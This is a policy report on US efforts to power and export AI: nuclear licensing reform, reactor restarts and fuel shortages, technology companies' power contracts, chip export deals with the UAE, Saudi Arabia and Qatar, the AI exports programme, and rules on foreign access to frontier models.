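Reopening a plant is fast because the reactor and its power lines already exist, but few closed plants are still intact. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion towards restarting the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022, would be the first American plant to restart after entering decommissioning. Its owner, Holtec, had aimed to reopen it by the end of 2025, but worn steam-generator tubes needed repair, and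 in July 2026 the department still described Palisades as a restart project.

A company needs NRC approval to build a commercial power reactor. NRC staff review the design's safety and the site's environmental effects, an independent advisory committee examines the safety case, and opponents can demand a hearing. The company can apply for one combined licence, or for a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Most developers of new designs choose the second option because it lets them start building before they finish the design.

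The Energy Department and the armed forces can approve some reactors for their own purposes without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump classed privately built test reactors as research, provided the department has enough control over them and they produce no commercial electricity. This classification matters because Congress gave the NRC jurisdiction over reactors meant to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use.

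Aalo Atomics, a Texas company in the department's pilot programme, has already come close to that line. It described its test reactor as demonstrating the nuclear components of the 10 MW units it will sell to AI data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). It also plans to power a data centre at Idaho National Laboratory in 2027 with the AI infrastructure company Crusoe (Patel, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*, 2026). If Crusoe pays for the electricity, it will be hard to argue that the reactor produces no commercial power. Ten megawatts would run about 4,300 Blackwell chips, roughly 1% of the number a gigawatt campus could run.

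### The ADVANCE Act and the orders of May 2025

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large bipartisan majorities, and Biden signed it in July 2024. It more than halved the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews, and it set a 25-month limit for deciding on applications to build already approved designs at or next to existing nuclear sites. It also directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

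Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with four executive orders. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The deadlines can be paused only if the applicant fails to do its part. To enforce them, the NRC must cap the fees it charges by the hour. The order does not provide for automatic approval when a deadline passes.

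The order on national security directed the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres that are at Energy Department sites, or work with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. Their power supplies would count as defence-critical infrastructure, which the secretary can protect with emergency orders under the Federal Power Act once the president declares a grid security emergency. The designation does not replace a reactor licence, but it could give a company's ordinary commercial computing priority in an emergency because part of the same building is used for defence work.

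The other two orders set up the reactor pilot programme and dealt with fuel, loans and large plants. The table shows how the main targets stood in December 2026.

| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three pilot reactors sustaining a chain reaction | 4 July 2026 | Met, with four |
| Proposals for all the new NRC rules | February 2026 | Missed; major proposals came in July and September |
| Final versions of those rules | November 2026 | Missed; three final rules by mid-November |
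| Advanced reactor operating at an Energy Department site | November 2027 | Open; tests only |
| Army-regulated reactor on a US base | 30 September 2028 | Open |
| 5 GW of upgrades, and ten large reactors under construction | 2030 | Open |
| National capacity of 400 GW, up from about 100 | 2050 | Open, and far behind the necessary pace |

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026) lists the four pilot reactors that met the July deadline. Antares, Deployable Energy and Aalo ran theirs at Idaho National Laboratory, and Valar Atomics ran one in Utah. Trump had asked for a programme outside the national laboratories, but three of the four reactors ran at one. In August, Oklo's reactor in Texas became the first in the programme to run on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*).

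The Antares and Aalo tests were at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Such a test confirms the reactor physics and shows that a company can obtain fuel and build a core, which Aalo did in under eight months. It doesn't test whether the cooling system, turbine and fuel will work together for years. Antares's first reactor meant to produce electricity was still going through the department's review in October (Patel (2026), in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*).

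Meeting the goal for large reactors in the Federal Register's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025) depends mostly on money. The administration plans $17.5 billion in loans towards ten of them (Patteson, *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*, 2026). The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost a combined $35 billion or so and were seven years late. At that price, the loans would cover a tenth of the cost of ten reactors. Kaufman calculates that reaching 400 GW of nuclear capacity would take about a dozen such reactors every year until 2050 (*13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power*).

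### The new licensing rules

By mid-November 2026 the NRC had announced three final rules that carry out parts of the order:

- **Test results.** Applicants can use data from Energy and Defense Department demonstration reactors. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- **Hearings.** A hearing starts soon after the NRC accepts an objection for argument, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their review. The NRC aims to complete most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
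- **Safety committee.** The independent advisory committee concentrates on new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

The largest changes are still proposals, including a 553-page licensing rule from July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), narrower environmental reviews and a new framework for very small reactors. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in September that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

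Reviews have become faster. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued construction permits to TerraPower after about 24 months and to the Tennessee Valley Authority after about 16 (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)). It issued one for X-energy's project at a Dow chemical site in Texas after about 19 months (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)). All three projects still need operating licences.

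Trump's executive orders are only partly responsible for faster licensing. In November 2024, before he took office, the NRC approved two Kairos test reactors after a 16-month review, although it already knew the design from an earlier application. The industry's trade association also credits the ADVANCE Act (NEI's *Nuclear Executive Orders*).

### From application to power at Kemmerer

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building a 345 MW reactor called Natrium near a coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium cools the reactor, and a tank of molten salt stores heat so that the plant can briefly deliver 500 MW.

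| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Energy Department selects TerraPower and later agrees to pay up to about $2 billion, half the estimated cost |
| December 2022 | TerraPower postpones the 2028 opening by at least two years because it has lost its Russian fuel supply |
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| June 2024 | Work begins on the non-nuclear parts of the site |
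| March 2026 | The NRC issues the permit |
| September 2026 | The lead contractor, Bechtel, leaves, and TerraPower seeks a replacement |
| 2031 | Planned first commercial power, if the NRC has granted an operating licence |

If the plant opens in mid-2031, it will have taken 87 months from application to power. The permit review took 24 of those months, or 28%, and site work was under way for 21 of them. Construction after the permit accounts for the other 63 months, and the company expects the operating-licence review to run in parallel. An 18-month permit review would have saved at most six months, while the fuel shortage delayed the plant by at least 24.

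TerraPower has kept its 2031 date for the Natrium plant despite losing Bechtel as lead contractor (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*). That looks optimistic, because it has to rebid the engineering, procurement and construction contract (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*) and was still choosing component suppliers that month (World Nuclear News, 2026, *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components*).

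The NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only the two at Vogtle. A South Carolina utility abandoned two others after it and its partner had spent about $9 billion. Trump's claim that the NRC "failed to license new reactors" omits the reactors that were licensed but never built. Supporters of reform can fairly object that the length of NRC reviews understates the burden of regulation, because companies also spend years preparing an application and strict requirements make construction slower and more expensive.

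### The shortage of enriched fuel

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Today's plants use fuel enriched to at most about 5%. Natrium, X-energy's reactor and several others need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. HALEU allows designers to build smaller cores that run longer between refuellings.

Russia was the only country selling HALEU commercially when TerraPower planned its plant. Congress has since banned Russian uranium, with waivers that end in 2028, and Utility Dive notes that the ban cuts off a key source of HALEU. The American company Centrus had made only about 900 kilograms for the Energy Department by mid-2025, and its plant makes roughly that much a year. The department has estimated that developers could need more than 40 tonnes by 2030, which would take the plant over 40 years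 to make.

Trump ordered the Energy Department to set aside at least 20 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) for private reactors that power AI and other infrastructure at its sites. This would supply the first few projects but would not last. The government must also keep enough enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. The department has conditionally promised HALEU to eight companies. In January 2026 it announced $2.7 billion for domestic enrichment, including a plant at Paducah, but new plants will take several years.

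A developer can avoid the need for HALEU by choosing a reactor that runs on ordinary fuel, as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Aalo have. Such a reactor still depends on imports, because American plants buy much of their enriched uranium from Europe and Russia. But Western suppliers can replace the Russian share far sooner than they can build a HALEU industry.

### What technology companies have bought

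The table gives the main contracts and the capacities the companies announced.

| Buyer | Seller and plant | Capacity | Signed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | 2024, enlarged June 2025 | Partly delivered; the rest by 2032 |
| Microsoft | Constellation, Crane | 835 MW | September 2024 | Promised for 2027 |
| Google | Kairos, new reactors | Up to 500 MW | October 2024 | Promised for 2030 to 2035 |
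| Amazon | Energy Northwest, X-energy reactors | 320 MW, up to 960 MW | October 2024 | Promised for the 2030s |
| Meta | Constellation, Clinton | 1,121 MW | June 2025 | Plant running; contract starts in June 2027 |
| Google | NextEra, Duane Arnold | 615 MW | October 2025 | Promised for early 2029 |
| Meta | Vistra, three plants | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW of upgrades | January 2026 | Plants running; upgrades by 2034 |
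| Meta | TerraPower, new reactors | Up to 2,800 MW | January 2026 | Promised from 2032 |
| Meta | Oklo, new reactors | Up to 1,200 MW | January 2026 | Promised from 2030 |

About 5,200 MW of this comes from reactors already in operation. Contracts for that power secure supply for the buyer but add none to the grid, so other customers must get theirs elsewhere. Sellers argue that a long contract can keep a plant open. The argument is persuasive for Clinton, which Constellation's predecessor nearly closed in 2017 and whose state subsidy ends in 2027, but less so for a profitable plant such as Susquehanna.

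About 7,300 MW more would be new or restored capacity, of which only the two restarts, totalling 1,450 MW, are due before 2030. Several contracts for new reactors are options or framework agreements that the buyer can leave if costs rise. These agreements help developers raise money and find suppliers, but planners should not count them as future supply as they would a plant under construction.

### Whether speed weakens the regulator

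The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Trump had also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a reason. The next month, Politico reported that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team had told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had tested.

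Nieh rejected the charge. He told Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, like any executive agency, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He called the 18-month limit a challenge the agency sets itself and said his staff would take longer if safety required it.

The final rule on test data lends him some support. Trump had wanted the NRC to look only at new risks in a design the other departments had tested. Under the rule, applicants can also use earlier tests to demonstrate safety, but the NRC still evaluates each commercial project independently. The NRC also missed Trump's November deadline rather than rush out the remaining rules. Still, commissioners who know the president can dismiss them may hesitate to refuse a project he favours, and that hesitation would not show in a published rule.

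The risk is greater on radiation limits. Trump said there was no sound scientific basis for the standard assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. A US National Academies panel endorsed that assumption in 2006, and in 2021 the NRC refused petitions to drop it. The evidence at very low doses is uncertain, so there is a respectable case for a fixed limit below which operators need not reduce doses further. But if the NRC reverses its position because of an order rather than new evidence, it will be hard to describe the decision as its own.

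The objection applies most strongly to the Energy Department's route. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted reactors and judged their safety, and the pilot programme again gives both jobs to one agency. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without public notice, removing hundreds of pages of requirements. The department can answer that small reactors contain far less radioactive material than a large plant. That is a good reason to simplify the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret.

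Even officials who care only about powering AI have a reason to want an independent regulator, because an accident at one plant can lead to the shutdown of others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months, including those the tsunami had not hit. A parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the operator, the regulator and the government.

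## Supplying chips and data centres to partner countries

American companies that cannot find enough power at home can build data centres abroad, and the US government also wants other countries to run their AI on American technology. Each sale to a partner country spreads that technology but puts chips, and sometimes model weights, where the United States has less control over them. Since January 2025 the government has tried three approaches: export caps for groups of countries, agreements with individual governments, and a programme that promotes complete packages of American AI.

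### Why be the default supplier

The first supplier of AI to a country is hard to displace. A tax office that has built its software on one company's cloud and models, for example, must rewrite and retest that software to change supplier. A country that starts with Nvidia will probably buy from it again when its chips need replacing, and Washington can threaten to block the next shipment. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls the United States the world's supplier of advanced compute and argues that it should export that compute, though not to China.

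The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) weighs the benefits of exports against the risks. Foreign companies might discover uses for AI that American ones miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad to serve their customers. But every export adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. The risk is greatest for model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

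How much control Washington can demand depends on the buyer's alternatives. A government will accept inspections and limits on its customers if it has no good alternative to Nvidia, but it may refuse if it can get nearly as much from China or is able to wait.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy any number of AI chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain rules. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. Every other country went into a middle tier with limits on quantity. BIS set those limits in total processing performance (TPP), and the table converts them into numbers of chips.

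| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, if the government gives security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

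BIS set the allowance for vetted companies at about the size of the cluster that frontier developers had needed 12 months earlier, so a vetted company could train good models but not the best. Several such companies could operate in one country, and their chips did not count towards the national cap.

Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with two million B200s could have placed up to 500,000 in the middle tier, including no more than 140,000 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

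The rule had merits. It gave companies three years of published numbers, and most middle-tier countries would never have reached the cap. But the dividing line offended friendly governments. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and Poland, a NATO ally, was not among them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that a middle-tier country could earn a higher cap but had no way to join the top tier. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count toward the cap. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that dividing the world in two would produce the opposite of what Biden intended.

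The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS has not issued the replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

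The old rule therefore stayed in the federal code for 18 months while officials ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and required licences for five more countries. No worldwide cap has replaced it, so how much compute a partner can buy now depends largely on its own agreement with Washington.

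### What the UAE agreed in May 2025

Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE during a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The main project is a data-centre campus planned to use five gigawatts of power. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus for itself and American cloud companies. The first large tenant is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project involving OpenAI and Oracle.

Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If all of them were B200s, one year's imports would be 23 times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary three-year cap for the whole country. The five-gigawatt campus could run about 2.1 million Blackwell chips, so filling it at that rate would take about four years.

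Deliveries started slowly because Commerce officials first wanted to see definite plans for Emirati investment in the United States. In November 2025 they approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42, about a third of the company's yearly share in the draft. Microsoft disclosed the same month that it had received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips in the UAE.

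In March 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In the May agreement, it also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. The two governments did not publish the full text of the agreement, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either side has broken the agreement.

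| What the UAE offered | What officials can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion of investment over ten years | Purchases, construction and official investment statistics | Whether the UAE would have invested the money anyway |
| Matching data centres in the United States | The power capacity of finished sites | Whether Emirati money made them possible |
| Protection against diversion | Serial numbers, customs records and prosecutions | Who uses the chips over a network |
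| Most chips in American hands | Deliveries and ownership | Who stands behind a cloud customer |

The investment pledge is the least credible promise. It averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output. BIS credits the UAE with over $1 trillion of foreign direct investment in the United States, but US statistics show only tens of billions, so the larger figure presumably includes shares and other financial holdings. The promise to match data centres is more credible because anyone can see whether a data centre exists and how much power it draws. But the UAE could meet it by buying into a project that American investors would otherwise have funded.

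### Licence-free access from July 2026

BIS made favourable treatment of the UAE a permanent part of its export rules on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, moved the country into group A:5, alongside close American partners, and removed it from the groups for concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and the country's own export-control system.

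The new status does not open the UAE to everyone. BIS still requires a licence for AI chips unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, which has three parts:

- **Government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
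- **G42 and its cloud company Core42**, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that specialises in AI.

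The condition on G42 is unusual. US courts and investigators could reach G42 more easily if it became an American company, but BIS did not explain what would count as becoming one. Moving its headquarters to Texas, for example, would add little security if Emirati owners kept control. BIS could make better use of the deadline by refusing to renew the approval until G42 had shown who uses its chips.

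BIS expects the rule to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year and save them $950 in paperwork costs. For chips, that saving matters less than the loss of the chance to examine each large order before it ships. BIS still makes checks after delivery, through an export control officer stationed in the UAE, and the rules on prohibited users still apply to approved companies. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule on remote access suggests that if G42 wanted to rent more than 333 B200s to a Chinese company, the chips would need a licence because the rule applies worldwide.

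### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has a similar bargain but less favourable legal terms. It has no equivalent of the UAE's July 2026 rule, so its state-owned AI company, Humain, still needs licences. In November 2025 Humain announced plans to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. Commerce approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of that number, on the condition that Humain met security and reporting requirements. The approval came on 19 November, the same date that the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* give for $20 billion of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia. That week the kingdom raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

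The most recent agreement, with Qatar, allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The local company's share is a third, compared with a fifth in the UAE draft. Qatar must meet requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

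The department linked the deal to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that Trump agreed with Qatar in 2025. That is more than five times Qatar's annual output, so the full amount is unlikely to materialise. The chip ceiling is a better basis for judging the agreement, since BIS can count deliveries against it.

Single-country agreements let Washington ask each government for what it can best provide, whether that is money, electricity or military help. They also favour countries that have something to offer a president. Kenya or Chile may be a safer place for American chips than some Gulf states, but neither can promise a trillion dollars. Each agreement also sets a precedent. A Saudi negotiator can now ask for the UAE's terms, and Washington will find it hard to explain a refusal without criticising a partner.

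### How the exports programme works

The American AI Exports Program, now renamed for Super Intelligence (SI), is meant to reach countries that have no such agreement. Trump ordered it in July 2025, but Commerce did not invite proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout until then as delayed and sometimes confused.

A group of companies applies as a "pre-set" consortium, a standing team that needs no particular buyer. The steps are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

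1. The group assembles a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The largest provider in each layer must be a member.
2. It chooses an American "anchor member" with experience of selling abroad, which submits the proposal and deals with the government.
3. It estimates how much of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Commerce presumes that 51% is enough.
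4. It shows that Americans own at least 51% of the company behind each model. An American company can instead supply and support a foreign open-weight model, but not a Chinese one.
5. It names its target markets and foreign competitors, explains how the package serves the national interest, and lists the federal help it wants.
6. Commerce checks that the proposal is complete, then aims to decide within 60 days after consulting other departments.

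Because Nvidia's chips and their memory come mostly from Taiwan and South Korea, a typical package might fall short of 51%. Commerce made the figure a presumption, so it can approve a package that falls below it or reject one that meets it. Commerce can also let a foreign "national champion" lead the hardware layer or supply the models in a package for its home country. That could help in France or India, where the government wants local companies to take part.

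The American AI Exports Program offers the consortia it chooses introductions to foreign officials, faster review of their export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. Its *AI Consortia* page advertises "priority access to federal financing", but the call for proposals does not guarantee a loan or a licence. For most companies, faster licensing may be the more useful benefit, especially now that sales to Malaysia or Brazil can require a licence.

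In July 2026 the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied for proposals received on the last day. On the same day, BIS released the rule with new licence requirements, so one part of the department was promoting AI exports while another was restricting them. The two policies can work together if consortia get quick answers on safe sales.

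One of the 33 groups is led by the software company Salesforce. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's package as Salesforce's cloud and AI agents, running on the company's own and other firms' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It would probably sell abroad even without a federal designation.

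In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (June 2026) argued that the programme should be a tool of economic statecraft, not a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Three weeks after the first designations, it was too early to show that any sale had depended on them. Commerce could test whether its help makes a difference by recording, before it helps with a deal, whether the buyer had a Chinese offer, whether private banks had refused to lend, and what the American company planned to do without help. If the buyer had already chosen Microsoft, for example, Commerce should not count the contract as a success for the programme.

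The second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, may give better evidence. Companies can now apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer. A ministry that wants a translation service in local languages has little use for a package that also contains chips and data centres. A single deal also has a known buyer and rival bids, so officials can judge what their help changed.

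### Pax Silica

While Commerce promotes sales, the State Department is trying to secure the supplies they depend on. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its first declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The declaration sets out shared aims but does not require its signatories to buy or sell anything.

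In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Faster trade would help most with goods that hold up construction, such as transformers and chipmaking chemicals. Comparing how long those goods spend at the border before and after the programme began would show whether it works. The programme can do little about shortages caused by too few factories.

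Membership has not protected partners from American controls. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, and eleven months later BIS included it among five countries subject to licence requirements because of diversion. BIS had good grounds after Megaspeed, but a government considering whether to join could reasonably question the value of membership.

### What partners are building for themselves

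The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. All five together would hold about as many chips as the UAE's draft agreement allowed in one year. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security standards in line with those of the US.

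India approved a programme of about $1.2 billion in 2024 and has used it to offer researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices. American companies plan to spend far more there. In October 2025, Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion two months later. Singapore promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, training and industry. Malaysia has relied more on attracting foreign data centres, mostly in Johor, just across the border from Singapore.

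Nearly all these plans give a country its own data centre and control over who uses it, with chips that still come from Nvidia. Washington can count that as a success for American hardware, but it is less good for American cloud companies, which would rather rent out the chips themselves. Governments have reason to want this independence, because chips already in the country are much harder for Washington to take away. Within two years, the United States capped their purchases, dropped the caps and brought in new licences, and the cut-off of foreign model users in June 2026 showed that access to services can end as well.

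### Chinese chips and open models abroad

China cannot yet offer much competition in chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, apparently without closing a deal. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, after the plan drew attention in Washington. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so large exports would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips. It could compete more if its output grows, and it already sells telecoms equipment in many of these countries.

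Chinese models have spread much further because the open-weight ones also run on American chips. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, ahead of American models at 15.8%. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic over a similar period and nearly 30% in some weeks.

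DeepSeek's popularity among ordinary users varies greatly by country. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China at the end of 2025, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, where American services are restricted or absent. It also found DeepSeek unusually popular in parts of Africa, with shares of 11% to 14% in several countries. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and had to infer use from indirect data. Downloads are an even weaker measure, since a developer may download a model once and then never use it or serve a million people with it.

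Governments that buy American chips are also building on Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme moved its model for Southeast Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Qwen. Qwen was free, good at Asian languages and easy to adapt.

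The exports programme does little to keep buyers from using Chinese models. Its packages exclude them, but a buyer can install one after delivery. A competitive American open-weight model would probably do more than diplomatic advocacy, because it would remove the main reasons for choosing China's Qwen, which are price and freedom to adapt. American companies have been reluctant to give their best models away, and foreign governments would no longer depend on those companies once they did.

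### Objections and replies

Critics of the Gulf agreements say that the United States is moving its scarcest asset offshore. A host government could seize a data centre, demand access to it or cut off its power. War is also a danger, and Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE during the conflict with Iran. Supporters reply that American grids cannot connect new data centres fast enough and that the UAE must match the data centres it builds at home with equal ones in the United States. They can also argue that the five-gigawatt campus is relatively small, equal to only about 4% of the data-centre capacity BloombergNEF expects in the United States by 2030.

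That reply is persuasive when American companies are short of power. If they are short of chips, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre does not get. BIS says the July rule will not compromise construction at home, but it did not attach a condition like the one on H200 sales to China, which forbids those sales from delaying American orders. Washington could also limit the danger by using Gulf data centres mainly to answer users' questions and keeping the training and most sensitive weights of frontier models in the United States.

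Many of the same critics also worry about diversion. G42 once worked closely with Huawei, though it removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Chips would be hard to steal from a five-gigawatt campus run partly by American companies, because inspectors know where it is and can count the chips there. Remote use of the chips is a greater risk. The approval of all Emirati government agencies also creates a weak point, because a ministry can now receive chips at smaller sites that BIS has not reviewed in advance.

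Others object that federal loans and diplomacy subsidise rich companies without a strategy. Defenders answer that China supports Huawei with cheap state credit and that an American bidder without similar help can lose even with a better product. That argument justifies helping an American company compete against a Chinese bid, particularly in poorer countries that cannot borrow easily, but not helping one sell to a Gulf state that has plenty of money and wants Nvidia's chips anyway.

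The most serious objection concerns the president's financial interests. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. In 2025 MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, four days before Trump took office, investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House denies any conflict and says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

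Nobody has shown that these payments influenced the chip decisions, and there are ordinary strategic reasons for an agreement with the UAE. Biden's officials had also approved smaller shipments there. But a president whose children run his trust can still know who has paid his family's company, and suspicion is hard to dispel while the terms of the 2025 agreement are unpublished. Publishing the chip numbers, security conditions and investment commitments, as Commerce partly did for Qatar, would let Congress judge whether the UAE received better terms than its security record justified.

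## Deciding who abroad may use the strongest models

Most people abroad who use American AI do so over the internet, through models running on chips in someone else's data centre. The US government left control of this access almost entirely to the companies until June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two new Anthropic models. It lifted the order 18 days later. Washington still has no general rule on who abroad may use a frontier model, but foreign customers now know that it can cut them off suddenly.

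### Weights, hosted access and copying

A model's weights are the model itself, so anyone who has the file can run it without the developer's permission and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy. Trade-secret law punishes people who steal weights, and general export rules forbid sending them to certain users, such as a foreign weapons programme. For 22 months the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had a specific control on weights, which it never enforced.

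With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and the customer sees only the answers, so the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this applies as long as the user cannot download the software or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for large amounts of rented computing power, but it did not make ordinary use of a chatbot an export.

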